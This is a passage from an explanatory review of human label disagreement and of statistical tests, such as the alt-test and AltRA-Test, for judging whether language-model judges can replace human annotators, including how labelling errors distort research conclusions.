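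For each pair, the researchers set aside ten ratings and fitted two statistical models to the rest. One was a single bell curve, the pattern expected from random error around one true answer. The other could combine several bell curves, as if the raters had formed clusters with different answers. For most pairs, the two models predicted the set-aside ratings equally well, so one answer plus noise was an adequate description. Where they differed, the model with several curves nearly always predicted better. This means the clusters also appeared in ratings that had not been used to fit the model, which random error would not produce.

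This is good evidence that some disagreement is reproducible, but it doesn't identify its source. The researchers deliberately kept their instructions light, so two clusters may reflect two readings of the task. Revising the codebook could merge such clusters.

*The "Problem" of Human Label Variation* (Plank, 2022) brought this research together under the term human label variation, which covers disagreement, subjectivity and questions with several plausible answers. Plank argues that such variation affects training and evaluation as well as data collection, so a developer can't deal with it just by cleaning the labels.

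Majority votes can also hide differences between groups. *Can Reasoning Help Large Language Models Capture Human Annotator Disagreement?* (Ni, Fan and colleagues, 2025) cites *When the Majority Is Wrong* (Eve Fleisig, Rediet Abebe and Dan Klein, 2023) on this point. Disagreement about hate speech often follows annotators' social and cultural backgrounds. If only two of ten annotators belong to the group that a post insults, the other eight can outvote them on whether it is hateful, however well the two understand the insult.

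Individual annotators also have stable habits. Chen, Hong and colleagues (2026), in *Human Label Variation as Stable Signal*, studied four people who had labelled the same sentence pairs and explained their choices. A classifier given one annotation identified the annotator 57 per cent of the time, compared with 25 per cent for guessing. Given the average of 50 annotations by the same person, it was right 96 per cent of the time. Some of this accuracy came from writing habits, such as the length of the explanations, but the four also used the labels at different rates. A stable habit can still be an error, since a person can misread a codebook the same way every time.

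### The case for inferring one true label

Other researchers try to recover one right answer from conflicting labels. Huang, Zong and colleagues (2026), in *Reliability-Aware LLM Alignment from Inconsistent Human Feedback*, do this for preference labels. They assume that every comparison has a true result (A is better, B is better, or the two are tied) which nobody observes directly. Their method estimates these results and the annotators' reliability together, by repeating two steps:

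1. Use the current estimates of reliability to calculate how probable each true result is.
2. Use those probabilities to estimate again how often each annotator chooses A, B or a tie when each of the three is true.

The calculation in step 1 is

$$P(T=t \mid \text{labels}) \propto \pi_t \prod_{j} C^{(j)}_{t,\,y_j}$$

where $\pi_t$ is how common result $t$ is overall, $y_j$ is annotator $j$'s label, and $C^{(j)}_{t,y_j}$ is the probability that this annotator gives that label when $t$ is true. Leave out ties, and suppose that A and B are equally likely to be better. Three annotators who are each right 60 per cent of the time choose B, and one who is right 90 per cent of the time chooses A. The evidence for A is 0.9 × 0.4³, or 0.058, and the evidence for B is 0.1 × 0.6³, or 0.022. A is therefore the better answer with a probability of 73 per cent, although it lost the vote by three to one.

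The team then drops the inferred ties and gives less weight in training to pairs on which reliable annotators disagree. On MultiPref, a dataset of 10,461 comparisons by 227 annotators, this raised the Arena-Hard win rate of a small Llama model trained with DPO from 43.7 to 46.6 per cent. Most of the other combinations of model and training method also improved, but a Qwen model trained with DPO fell from 78.2 to 77.1 per cent on the same benchmark.

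Assuming a true label is reasonable when the answer doesn't depend on who is asked, such as whether a reply gets a drug's dose wrong. It is also reasonable when annotators are meant to reproduce the designers' judgment, because the designers could in principle rule on every case. In both cases, the method can be better than a majority vote if each annotator has labelled enough items. Huang and colleagues found that some of the lowest reliability scores in MultiPref belonged to people who had labelled very few items.

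The assumption fails when groups have different preferences. Suppose 60 per cent of annotators like blunt answers, 40 per cent dislike them, and bluntness decides half the comparisons. If the method starts from the majority vote, it will rate the larger group as always right and the smaller group as right half the time. With two options, tossing a coin would do as well, so the smaller group's labels will have no influence, even on comparisons where bluntness doesn't matter. Huang and colleagues say that their latent preference is only a statistical summary and isn't meant to impose one objectively correct answer, but the calculation still treats every departure from it as an error.

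Their results also partly support the other side. On MultiPref, 12 per cent of comparisons were ties under simple voting and 29 per cent were ties under their method, which suggests that many apparent winners were arbitrary. The improved win rates can't show whether the minority's preferences survived, because the benchmarks score answers by a judge model's preference.

### How a model can beat people on agreement and erase a minority

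Suppose everyone reads a reply carefully, and 60 per cent call it harmful while 40 per cent call it safe. Two people chosen at random will both say "harmful" 36 per cent of the time and both say "safe" 16 per cent of the time, so they agree 52 per cent of the time. A model that always gives the majority answer agrees with a random person 60 per cent of the time. That is more often than two people agree with each other, even though the model's labels leave out the minority view.

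A model that reproduced the split, by answering "harmful" 60 per cent of the time, would score only 52 per cent. A developer who compared the two on agreement would pick the one that conveys less about human opinion. If a share $p$ of people holds the majority view, the advantage of always giving the majority answer is

$$p - \big[p^2 + (1-p)^2\big] = (1-p)(2p-1)$$

The advantage is 8 percentage points for a 60–40 split and peaks at 12.5 points for a 75–25 split. It disappears only when people are unanimous or evenly divided.

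The model's labels leave out this disagreement. If 60 per cent of people would call each of 1,000 replies harmful, one human label per reply would mark about 600 as harmful, while the model would mark all 1,000. If the split comes from the two groups in the antidepressant example, the model agrees with 90 per cent of one group and 30 per cent of the other.

A developer may still need a single decision, since a filter either blocks a reply or lets it through. Following the majority is only one way to make that decision. A cautious developer might block any reply that at least 20 per cent of people consider harmful, but can do so only if the labels preserve the percentage for each reply.

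### Alternatives to one label per item

The simplest alternative is a label distribution, which records the share of people who chose each answer. The antidepressant reply would be "60 per cent harmful" instead of "harmful". The share is an estimate, with a standard error of

$$\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}}$$

for $n$ annotators. At 60 per cent, this is about 22 percentage points with five annotators, 13 with 15 and 7 with 50. Collecting 15 labels for every item in a training set would usually cost too much, but a developer can do it for the sample used to test a judge model. Even a few extra labels help. In simulations by Guerdan and colleagues, decisions to block or allow an item that relied on one human rating differed from the whole population's decision on 30 per cent of items. Moving from one rating to three improved the choice of judge more than any other change they tested.

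The distribution of labels also affects training. If people prefer answer A in 60 per cent of comparisons, the Bradley-Terry formula puts A's score 0.41 points ahead. If the developer replaces these labels with the majority's choice, A appears to win every time, and training will keep pushing the two scores apart. Aroyo and Welty use distributions to give unclear sentences less weight in training and evaluation. That makes sense for extracting medical facts, but a harm benchmark that did the same would give contested replies the least weight.

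The developer can also record labels by group, noting that 90 per cent of people with experience of stopping the drug call the reply harmful, compared with 30 per cent of the others. This shows who would lose from each decision, which the overall figure of 60 per cent does not. But it multiplies the number of annotators needed, and someone still has to decide how much weight to give each group. Recording "safe" as the second group's view would also erase the 30 per cent of its members who disagree, just as an overall majority vote erases the minority.

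A third option is to let each annotator accept several answers, as the sample specification for harm labels did. Guerdan and colleagues call a rating task indeterminate when more than one rating can be correct. Suppose 30 of 100 people think only "harmful" is reasonable, 30 think only "safe" is, and 40 think both are. If 30 of those 40 pick "harmful" when they have to choose one answer, the result is 60–40. If only 10 of them do, it is 40–60, although nobody's opinion of the reply has changed. A 60–40 result could also come from 100 people who each consider only one answer reasonable. When the people in the example can select both answers, 70 per cent accept "harmful" and 70 per cent accept "safe".

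If undecided people tend to pick "harmful" and an undecided model tends to pick "safe", the two will seem to disagree even when both are responding to the same ambiguity, which can distort the choice of a judge model. In the toxicity dataset that Guerdan and colleagues used, one answer combined "not toxic" with "hard to say". They calculated how well each judge would match human filtering decisions, depending on how many of the people who gave that answer would also have accepted "toxic". If up to 20 per cent would have, Claude Sonnet 3.5 was the best of five judges. If 30 per cent would have, Mistral Small was best, matching 84 per cent of decisions compared with Sonnet's 55 per cent. The dataset can't show which assumption is right. The final version of the study, *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems under Rating Indeterminacy* (2025), found a similar problem across 11 rating tasks and nine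 commercial models, where the usual method chose judges that performed up to 31 per cent worse.

Chua and colleagues collected ratings of this kind in Malaysia. Their example is the year of the country's independence, for which a reader might accept 1957, when the Federation of Malaya became independent, or 1963, when Malaysia was formed. Twenty participants judged model answers to 107 prompts on subjects such as religion, language and work. Each prompt had three answers and three raters, who could accept any number of the answers. On 79 per cent of prompts, at least two of the three raters accepted more than one answer, so training on a single winner would have discarded answers that raters had accepted.

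That figure is weaker evidence of a hidden consensus than it seems. Participants accepted 625 of the 963 answers they rated, or 65 per cent. If they had accepted answers at random at that rate, about 80 per cent of prompts would still have had two or more answers with majority support. On 21.5 per cent of prompts, two or more answers were accepted by all three raters, compared with about 18 per cent expected by chance. With 107 prompts, that difference is too small to mean much.

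The individual ratings are more informative. In 70 per cent of cases, a participant accepted more than one answer to a prompt, and a forced choice would have hidden this. Participants also explained their ratings, and some gave specific, sensible reasons for accepting a losing answer. One losing answer, for example, interpreted a village proverb as a gentle invitation instead of an insult. However, three raters assigned at random can't show whether support for an answer follows region, religion or ethnicity.

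### Whether models can predict human disagreement

If a model could predict how people would split, a developer might not need many labels per item. Ni and colleagues tested such predictions with models of 8 to 671 billion parameters on hate speech, emotions in online posts and preferences between chatbot answers. They used two measures because each misses some errors. The first is the correlation between human and predicted variance, $p(1-p)$, where $p$ is the share of people who choose one of two labels. It shows how well the model identifies the items people dispute. The second is the average gap between the predicted and actual shares. If a model predicts 20 per cent when the true share is 80 per cent, its variance is correct but it predicts the wrong majority, and only the second measure detects the error.

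The wording of the prompt greatly affects how well a model estimates human disagreement. Prompting for the percentage of annotators who would say yes gave a better variance correlation in 95 per cent of comparisons than prompting for the most likely answer ten times and counting the replies. Repeated sampling was usually better at finding the majority label, but a developer who uses variation between runs to estimate human disagreement is using the weaker method. A model's confidence in the majority label is not a substitute either. On a 60–40 item, a model can correctly give "harmful" as the majority answer with high confidence, without any indication that 40 per cent of annotators disagreed.

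In 70 per cent of comparisons, ordinary chat models predicted the split on highly disputed items better when they reasoned before answering. Models trained to reason on problems with checkable answers, such as mathematics, beat the chat models on those items in only 18 per cent of comparisons, and longer reasoning rarely helped them. Results on randomly chosen items were mixed. Ni and colleagues read a sample of outputs in which the two kinds of model differed. In 85 per cent of them, the reasoning-trained model's output focused on the guidelines and treated them as if everyone would apply them in the same way, while the chat model's output took account of people's different backgrounds.

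Even the better predictions were poor. For preferences between chatbot answers, the average variance correlation was below 0.2, so using these models to choose which pairs need more human labels would miss many disputed ones. The correlation was higher for hate speech, at about 0.36. On the most disputed items, where the minority share was between a third and a half, the prompted models had an average error of 19 to 29 percentage points, depending on the task and set-up. Answering "50 per cent" every time would have been off by at most 17 points. That comparison is somewhat unfair, because the models weren't told that these items were disputed, but it shows that they often predicted a consensus that didn't exist. The models date from early 2025 or before, so current ones need a new test.

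The team also trained small classifiers on thousands of human labels, and these often predicted the splits better than the best prompted model. On disputed chatbot preferences, the better classifier's average error was only 9 points, but on a random sample its variance correlation was 0.003. It had probably learned to predict a near-even split for every pair rather than to identify the pairs people disputed. Adding worked examples to a language model's prompt improved predictions for hate speech but worsened them for chatbot preferences.

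Some developers instead tell a model to answer as a particular kind of person, such as an older woman or a religious conservative, and combine the answers from many personas. According to *The Impact of Annotator Personas on LLM Behavior Across the Perspectivism Spectrum* (2025), researchers still dispute how much this changes the labels. It is also hard to separate the effect of the assigned persona from the model's own tendencies.

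A real person's past labels are a better starting point than a demographic description, but putting them in a prompt doesn't work well. Chen and colleagues gave two small models up to 50 of an annotator's past answers, a written profile of that annotator, or both, and the resulting imitations were weak and unstable. Training a separate version of the model on each annotator's labels and explanations worked better, and it improved further when training also contrasted that person's answers with other annotators' answers to the same items. This requires a long record of labels from every person imitated. A developer should also check the predictions for each group separately. In the antidepressant example, a model that predicts 60 per cent for both groups would match the overall split exactly but be off by 30 points for each group.

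## Testing whether a model can replace a human annotator

A developer with several human labels for each item can count how often a judge model matches the annotators' majority vote. That count alone can't show whether the model could replace a person, because people don't always match the majority either, and how often they do depends on the task.

*The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge* (Calderon, Reichart and Dror, 2025) introduces a statistical test of whether a model can take an annotator's place without an unacceptable loss, and applies it to six models on ten datasets. In one dataset, annotators chose from 16 types of relationship between two words, and any two annotators agreed only 33 per cent of the time. Gemini 1.5 Pro matched the majority on just 39 per cent of these items but passed the test. In another dataset, annotators answered questions about how climate articles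 framed their subject, and agreed 79 per cent of the time. Mistral-v3 matched the majority on 66 per cent of these items and failed.

Comparing a model with human annotators by how often each matches the annotators' majority vote favours the humans, because each person's own vote helps to form the majority. Suppose three annotators and a model each answer 80 per cent of yes-or-no questions correctly, and their mistakes are unrelated. Each annotator will match the majority on 84 per cent of the questions, but the model will match it on only 74 per cent, even though it is equally accurate.

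### The alternative annotator test

Calderon and colleagues avoid this by comparing the model and each annotator with everyone else. Their alternative annotator test, or alt-test, needs at least three people who label the same items:

1. Set one annotator aside. For each item, find the share of the other annotators who chose the same label as that person, and the share who chose the same label as the model.
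2. Count the items on which the model does at least as well as the person, and the items on which the person does at least as well as the model. Ties go into both counts.
3. Test whether the model falls short by less than a margin, $\varepsilon$, chosen in advance.
4. Repeat this for every annotator. The model passes if it "wins" against at least half of them.

For annotator $j$, the two hypotheses in step 3 are

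$$H_0:\ \rho_j^f \le \rho_j^h - \varepsilon \qquad\qquad H_1:\ \rho_j^f > \rho_j^h - \varepsilon$$

where $\rho_j^f$ is the share of items on which the model does at least as well as the annotator, and $\rho_j^h$ is the share on which the annotator does at least as well as the model. A paired t-test decides between them. Running one test per annotator gives the model several chances to win by luck, so the team applies a standard correction that limits the expected share of false wins to 5 per cent.

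Suppose the developer sets aside one of three trained students who labelled 100 replies. The student and the model do equally well on 72 replies, the model does better on 13 and the student on 15. The model is then at least as good on 85 per cent of replies and the student on 87 per cent. The model wins with a margin of 0.15 (p ≈ 0.008), even though the student did slightly better, but loses with a margin of 0.10 (p ≈ 0.07).

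The verdict therefore depends heavily on the margin. In Calderon and colleagues' experiments, nearly every model passed on nearly every dataset when the margin was above 0.3, and nearly every model failed when it was below 0.05, so a developer who picks the margin after seeing the results can get almost any verdict. The team suggests 0.2 for experts, 0.15 for skilled annotators such as students, and 0.1 for crowd workers, because a model saves more money when it replaces someone expensive. But experts often label the items where mistakes do the most harm, so a developer labelling dangerous medical advice may want a smaller margin.

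With the right prompt, at least one model passed the test on nine of the ten datasets. Results also varied within datasets. Models passed when labelling the colours of skin lesions but did poorly on asymmetry and irregular borders, so a developer should test each kind of label separately.

The alt-test can also pass a poor model when one label is very common. In a dataset of summaries, people gave the top score for consistency 89 per cent of the time. Mistral-v3 also gave mostly top scores and passed on consistency, although the correlation between its scores and people's across the whole dataset was only 0.12. The same problem can arise with harm labels. In the earlier example, 1 per cent of replies are harmful and two annotators each mislabel 5 per cent of replies. A model that calls every reply safe would match each annotator on 94 per cent of replies, more often than the annotators match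 each other. Calderon and colleagues offer a version of the test that gives rare labels more weight.

The test can also be adapted for cases in which only one person's judgment counts, such as the designer who wrote a content policy. The developer recruits less expert annotators and tests whether the model matches the expert better than they do. If those annotators are badly suited to the task, outperforming them is weak evidence that the model can replace the expert.

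The t-test needs at least 30 items per annotator, and Calderon and colleagues recommend 50 to 100. A margin of 0.1 typically required 100 to 150 items. Published uses are often near the lower end. For example, *Don't `Well, Actually' Me Unless You Know What You're Talking About* (2026) reports two tests with three graduate students, on 74 and 72 items.

### Non-inferiority and equivalence

The alt-test is a non-inferiority test. A pass is evidence that the model is not worse than a person by more than the margin, so a model much better than people will also pass. *From Directions to Regions* (2026) treats a pass as evidence that a model is "statistically indistinguishable" from human annotators, which is a stronger claim. That description may be accurate, since the model's labels matched each person's perfectly in that task, but the pass alone doesn't support it.

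To show that a model is equivalent to human annotators, a researcher needs an equivalence test, which the model passes only if it is neither worse nor better than people by more than a set margin. Suppose agreement among human annotators has an alpha of 0.60 and the margin is 0.04. A model that raises alpha to 0.70 can pass a non-inferiority test but should fail an equivalence test. A non-inferiority test suits a developer who wants one good label per item, but an equivalence test is better when the labels need to vary as human labels do, because a model can raise agreement by leaving out minority views.

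He, Leng and colleagues (2025), in *Can We Hide Machines in the Crowd?*, base an equivalence test on Krippendorff's alpha. They calculate alpha for a group of people, then replace each person in turn with the model and recalculate it. They repeat this on random samples of the items and test whether the average change in alpha is within a set margin of zero. The margin is a fraction, such as 0.5, of the difference in alpha between two separate groups of people.

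They tried this with GPT-4o mini on film ratings from MovieLens and on judgments of the truthfulness of political statements from a dataset based on the fact-checking site PolitiFact.

| | MovieLens | PolitiFact |
|---|---|---|
| Alpha among people | 0.199 | 0.098 |
| Alpha with the model in one person's place | 0.199 | 0.100 |
| Alpha with random labels in one person's place | 0.164 | 0.090 |
| Margin | 0.025 | 0.034 |
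| p-value for the model | 0.004 | 0.155 |
| Result for the model | Pass | Fail |

He and colleagues conclude that models can replace people more easily when rating films than when checking facts. The PolitiFact result is weak support for this, because the model changed alpha by only 0.002. The model failed the test because the estimates were too uncertain, and the margin varied widely between repetitions. Replacing one person in a group of 43 barely affects alpha whatever labels the replacement gives, and even random labels lowered it by just 0.008, well within the margin.

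Another weakness of the p-values is that the formula treats each random resample as a new observation, so a researcher can lower them by running more resamples without collecting more labels. On MovieLens, the p-value tended to fall as the number of resamples increased.

### AltRA-Test step by step

The alt-test and He and colleagues' test both need the same people to label many of the same items, which large labelling projects rarely arrange. In *STATe-of-Thoughts* (2026), 288 annotators rated ten pairs each, too few to test the model against individual annotators. The researchers therefore reported only how often the model did at least as well as the person it would replace.

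Omar, Dror and colleagues (2026), in *ALTRA-TEST*, propose a test that doesn't use annotators' identities. It needs at least three human labels per item, but they can come from different people each time. AltRA-Test works as follows:

1. From the $N$ labelled items, draw $N$ at random. The same item may come up more than once.
2. For each item drawn, pick three of its human labels at random. Together these form the human panel.
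3. Copy the panel and replace one label, chosen at random, with the model's label. This is the mixed panel.
4. Calculate alpha across all the items for the human panel ($R_h$) and for the mixed panel ($R_m$).
5. Calculate the change in alpha and add the allowed loss: $R_m - R_h + \varepsilon$.
6. Repeat steps 1 to 5 several hundred times. The model passes if the fifth percentile of the results is above zero, which means that about 95 per cent of them are positive.

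The allowed loss depends on how much people disagree:

$$\varepsilon = c\,\frac{k_c}{k}\,(1 - R_h)$$

Here $k$ is the number of labels in the panel and $k_c$ is the panel size for which the researchers chose $c$. Replacing one label has less effect in a larger panel, so the fraction $k_c/k$ reduces the margin in proportion. In the standard version, $k$ and $k_c$ are both 3 and $c$ is 0.1, so the mixed panel may show up to 10 per cent more disagreement than the human one.

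The test allows a larger loss in alpha when human annotators agree less with each other. If human alpha is 0.28, the allowed loss is 0.1 × (1 − 0.28) = 0.072, so alpha may fall to 0.208. If human alpha is 0.90, the allowed loss is only 0.01.

The model's shortfall can be larger than the margin because the mixed panel has two people and one model, so only two of its three pairs of labels include the model. If the model uses each label about as often as people do, a loss of 0.072 for the panel means that the model's agreement with a person is about 0.108 lower than agreement between two people. The test can therefore accept a model whose agreement with people is about 0.17 on the alpha scale, compared with 0.28 among people.

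Omar and colleagues chose $c$ by simulating annotators and models whose accuracy they controlled. With 200 items and four possible labels, the test passed 98 per cent of the models that were more accurate than people and about 1 per cent of those that were less accurate. With 100 items, it passed 88 per cent of the more accurate models. At the same rate of wrong passes, AltRA-Test passed more of the good models than the alt-test or a one-sided version of He and colleagues' test did.

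A good model is harder to recognise when there are only two possible labels. Even with 200 items, only 82 per cent of the more accurate models passed. A developer testing a choice between "harmful" and "safe" should therefore plan for more than the 100 items that Omar and colleagues recommend as a minimum. With three human labels per item, that minimum already requires 300 labels.

### How often models pass

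Omar and colleagues applied AltRA-Test to 18 models and 20 datasets of text, images, audio and video. Not every model could handle every kind of data, so they tested 201 model-dataset pairs. With the default prompt, which had the model reason before answering, models passed in 71 pairs, or 35 per cent. With each model's best prompt on each dataset, they passed in 95, or 47 per cent.

The second figure is probably too high, because the team chose the best of up to five prompting methods using the same items it used for the test.

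Whether a model passed depended more on the dataset than on the prompt. With the default prompt, every model passed when inferring star ratings from restaurant reviews, but none passed on persuasiveness, hate speech, image captions or the intensity of loneliness. Overall pass rates ranged only from 35 to 41 per cent across the prompting methods tried on all the models. The choice of model also mattered. Gemini 3.1 Pro passed with at least one prompt on 16 of 20 datasets, while two small Llama models each did so on two of 12.

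In 59 of the 71 default passes, alpha with the model was at least as high as alpha among people. In four other pairs, the model also matched or raised alpha but failed because the estimate was too uncertain.

For models that passed with 300 items, the team looked for the smallest sample that would have given the same result. The median was 111 items. The calculation leaves out models that failed even with 300, so it doesn't show that 100 items are always enough.

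One image dataset had trusted labels, so the team could check whether the models that passed the test were also accurate. People averaged 94 per cent accuracy. Eight of the nine combinations of model and prompt that were at least that accurate passed, and none of the 36 less accurate ones did. This is encouraging, but naming the object in a picture is a much clearer task than most alignment labelling.

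On the nine datasets that suited both tests, AltRA-Test and the alt-test gave the same verdict in 68 of 94 cases. They differed most on irony, where AltRA-Test accepted nine models and the alt-test none. A developer should therefore choose the test and its margin in advance.

### What a pass does not show

A model with bad labels can pass any of the three tests if the human annotators agree poorly, because each test compares the model with those annotators. Omar and colleagues simulated a model that labelled items at random. It never passed when human alpha was between 0.1 and 0.2, but it passed in 6 to 12 per cent of runs when alpha was between 0.05 and 0.1, and in 62 to 92 per cent when alpha was below 0.05. On a real dataset of speech quality, where human alpha was 0.05, all seven audio models passed with their best prompts.

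Rare harms can cause this problem even with careful annotators. In the example with 1 per cent harmful replies, human alpha is 0.14. Replacing one of three annotators with a model that labels every reply safe lowers alpha to 0.06. The true loss is 0.084, which is within the allowed loss of 0.086. Such a model would still rarely pass with a few hundred items, because the estimate of the loss would be too uncertain.

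Omar and colleagues advise using the test only when human alpha is at least 0.2. This threshold guards against accepting a random labeller, but it is far below the customary minimum of 0.667. A developer should always report human alpha with the test result. Calderon and colleagues make a similar recommendation, partly because a researcher could deliberately recruit weak annotators to help a model pass.

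Like alpha, replacement tests can't reveal mistakes that people and the model share. They can also reject a good model when only the people share a bias. In one simulation of this case, 91 per cent of the more accurate models passed AltRA-Test, compared with nearly all when the model shared the people's bias. The alt-test did worse at rejecting the less accurate models, accepting 18 per cent of them.

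Passing the test supports replacing one annotator, but not a whole panel. AltRA-Test keeps two human labels on every item and compares the model with a typical annotator, who may be less accurate than a panel's majority vote.

### The group-wise and equivalence variants

Omar and colleagues simulated two groups of annotators that had different correct answers. A model that followed the larger group often passed the test, even when it was somewhat less accurate than the people in that group. A model that followed the smaller group rarely passed when the larger group dominated, even if it reproduced the smaller group's answers well.

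The group-wise variant runs AltRA-Test separately on the labels from each group. On a chatbot safety dataset, four models passed when all the labels were pooled, but only one of them passed in all 13 demographic groups. Each group needs at least three labels per item, so the labels are expensive to collect.

A good model is also more likely to fail by chance when it is tested on many groups. If a model has an 88 per cent chance of passing in each group and the results are independent, it has only a 19 per cent chance of passing in all 13. The three models that failed in at least one group missed narrowly, so their failures may be partly due to chance. A developer should decide beforehand which groups the model must satisfy and collect enough items to test each group properly.

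The equivalence variant doesn't need group labels. A model passes only if it neither lowers nor raises alpha by more than the margin, so it fails if it makes the labels much more uniform than human ones. But this variant needs far more data. In simulations with a slightly wider margin ($c$ = 0.125), a model exactly as accurate as the human annotators passed only 7 per cent of the time with 100 items and 52 per cent with 300.

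Even a model that passes this variant may not reproduce human disagreement. Alpha combines all the items, so a model could be too uniform on disputed replies and too erratic on clear ones, and the two errors could cancel out. To detect this, the developer has to compare the distributions of human and model labels on individual items, which Omar and colleagues leave to future work.

### Using a second human coding as the yardstick

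*Are LLMs Reliable Coders of Communication Content in Economic Experiments?* (Baranski, Cooper and Lee, 2026) uses a simpler rule. People label the same texts twice, in separate projects, and the paper treats the difference between the two sets of labels as the disagreement to expect. A model is acceptable if its labels differ from one human set by no more than the other human set does.

They applied this to messages, such as promises to cooperate, that players sent one another in three published experiments. Three research assistants relabelled the messages, as did three models, each run five times. The team used the most common answer from each group. Across 16 categories, the average kappa was 0.750 between the models and the assistants, and 0.682 between the original human labels and the assistants. The share of messages in each category differed by an average of 4.2 percentage points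 between the models and the assistants, and 2.8 points between the two human sets.

This rule is useful when a developer has an older set of human labels. It also compares combined sets of labels, which brings it closer than AltRA-Test to showing whether models could replace a whole panel. However, the older set may be an easy standard to meet if its annotators had different instructions. Baranski and colleagues checked this by comparing individual assistants and models that had the same materials. Average kappa was 0.681 between a model and an assistant and 0.668 between two assistants, so the models still agreed with the assistants about as well as the assistants agreed with each other.

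The main weakness is that the team set no margin in advance. The 4.2-point gap is 1.5 times the 2.8-point gap, but the team accepts it because the difference is not statistically significant (p = 0.44). With only 16 categories to compare, such a test could easily miss a real difference. Collecting less data makes this standard easier to meet, whereas it makes a non-inferiority test harder to pass.

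The averages also did not show a serious problem in one category, talk of deals that left one player out. The assistants found such talk in 40 per cent of conversations, but the models found it in only 21 per cent. Players often used shorthand such as "50-50 me you?", which the models misread. After the team explained the shorthand in the prompt, the models found such talk in 43 per cent of conversations, and kappa rose from 0.46 to 0.76.

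Baranski and colleagues add a second requirement, that the machine labels lead to the same conclusions as the human ones. They use a simulation to show why agreement isn't enough. In the simulation, the assistants' labels were right 90 per cent of the time, and the model imitated the assistants instead of judging the messages independently. It agreed with them as often as a second group of assistants would, but it was right only 76 per cent of the time because it added its own mistakes to theirs.

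The agreement requirement held in 49 per cent of 2,500 simulated studies. In 36 per cent of the studies where it held, the model's labels and the assistants' labels led to different conclusions about whether a message's content predicted what its recipient did next. In nearly all of these cases, the relationship was statistically significant only with the assistants' labels. The true effect was 15 percentage points. The median estimate was 11.8 points with the assistants' labels and 7.6 with the model's.

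## How label errors distort results, and what a human-labelled sample can correct

In the simulation by Baranski and colleagues, labelling errors made a real effect look smaller than it was. Errors can also exaggerate an effect, reverse it or create one where none exists. Which items a judge model gets wrong affects the outcome more than how many it gets wrong.

### Differential error

Suppose a developer compares two chatbots that are equally harmful, and a judge model labels 1,000 replies from each.

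| | Chatbot A | Chatbot B |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful replies | 100 | 100 |
| Harmful replies the judge misses | 50 | 0 |
| Harmless replies the judge flags | 0 | 50 |
| Judge's accuracy | 95% | 95% |
| Harmful rate according to the judge | 5% | 15% |

The judge is right 95 per cent of the time for both chatbots, but its labels make B look three times as harmful as A. This could happen if A words its harmful replies politely and B is often blunt when it is harmless. Having the judge label more replies wouldn't help, because it would keep making the same kinds of errors at the same rate.

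This is differential error, meaning labelling error that is related to another variable under study, in this case which chatbot wrote the reply. Errors unrelated to the chatbot do less damage. If the judge missed 10 per cent of harmful replies and flagged 5 per cent of harmless ones for both chatbots, true rates of harmful replies of 20 and 10 per cent would be measured as 22 and 13.5 per cent. The gap would shrink from 10 points to 8.5, but the chatbots would still be ranked correctly.

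Ludwig, Mullainathan and Rambachan (2025), in *Large Language Models*, give the general rule for a regression in which the label is the outcome:

$$\beta = \beta^* + \lambda$$

Here $\beta^*$ is the effect trusted labels would give and $\beta$ is the effect machine labels give. The bias, $\lambda$, is the result of running the same regression on the model's errors (machine label minus trusted label). In the table, the average error is −0.05 for A and +0.05 for B, so the bias is 0.10, the whole apparent gap. A more complicated formula applies when the label is an explanatory variable instead of the outcome.

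Accuracy doesn't appear in this formula. Ludwig and colleagues prove that machine labels are safe for every possible comparison only if they match the trusted labels on every text. A less accurate model may still be safe for one particular comparison, but the developer can't know this without some trusted labels.

Dorner, Nastl and Hardt (2024), in *Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier*, calculate how a judge's accuracy limits the error in its estimates. If a judge agrees with the trusted labels on a share $r$ of items, its estimate of a rate can be wrong by up to $1-r$ in either direction. Two systems are therefore sure to be ranked correctly only if their true rates differ by more than $2(1-r)$. For a judge that is 95 per cent accurate, this threshold is 10 percentage points, while leading models often differ by only a few.

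A weak judge can rank a better model below a worse one. Suppose a judge answers 80 of 100 yes-or-no questions correctly, and the developer uses its answers as the answer key. Model A gets those 80 questions right and five more. Model B gets the same 80 right and 15 more. Where the judge was wrong, a correct answer is marked as an error, so A scores 95 against the key and B scores 85.

Yang and Wang (2026), in *Benchmark Illusion*, simulated a study of 10,000 patients to compare random and differential error. The simulated annotators recorded whether each patient's notes mentioned a side effect, such as a rash. The drug's true effect was 1.0 on the scale that logistic regression uses. One annotator was 93.6 per cent accurate but missed a quarter of the side effects in patients who took the drug and almost none in the others, which produced an estimate of 0.37. Another was 93.8 per cent accurate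 but missed side effects mostly in the comparison group, which raised the estimate to 1.43. A third, the least accurate, got 15 per cent of labels wrong at random, but its estimate of 0.62 was the closest to the true effect.

### How often the errors change conclusions

Yang and Wang tested whether differential error is common in real models by replacing the human labels in two published studies with model labels. In one, a trial of a literacy programme in American primary schools, human graders' scores for pupils' essays gave an effect of 0.44. Scores from eight models gave smaller positive effects, from 0.19 to 0.35. Gemma-3-27B came closest to the original effect, although its scores correlated less well with the human scores (0.65) than those of the best-correlated model (0.73).

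In the other study, crowd workers had labelled economic news from Russian state television. The original researchers concluded that the broadcasts tended to credit officials for good news. Some models' labels supported this conclusion, while others suggested that the broadcasts were more likely to blame officials for bad news. The crowd workers may have been wrong too, but at least some of the models must have been, because their labels led to opposite conclusions.

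Machine labels also often changed the conclusions of the 14 political science studies that Yang's earlier team relabelled. The third-party summary *Yang, Wang, Zhou & Xu (2025)* puts the share of changed conclusions at 37 per cent. According to a companion note, *LLM Choice Changes Research Conclusions 37% of the Time*, this means that the sign or the statistical significance of the result changed. Some of the original labels came from classifiers, so a changed conclusion isn't always worse.

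Newer models haven't removed the problem. Economists often have language models rate how exposed each occupation is to AI, then relate the ratings to jobs or pay. Yin, Vu and Persico (2026), in *How (un)Stable Are LLM Occupational Exposure Scores?*, had three frontier models rate the same tasks by the same rules. One model's average exposure rating was 3.6 times another's, and agreement between models was as low as 57 per cent. They used each model's ratings to compare how more and less exposed groups changed over time. Depending on the model, the estimated effect on individuals varied 2.4-fold, and the estimate for counties went from significantly negative to positive but not significant.

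*Large Language Model Hacking* (Baumann, Röttger and colleagues, 2025) reports the largest test. The team collected 13 million labels from 18 models on 37 annotation tasks and used them to test 2,361 hypotheses. Each hypothesis compared two groups of texts, for example whether Conservative manifestos in Britain contain more right-wing economic positions than Labour ones. The team ran each comparison with human labels and again with machine labels. They counted the machine result as wrong if it showed a significant difference where the human labels showed none, missed a difference that was significant with the human labels, or reversed its direction.

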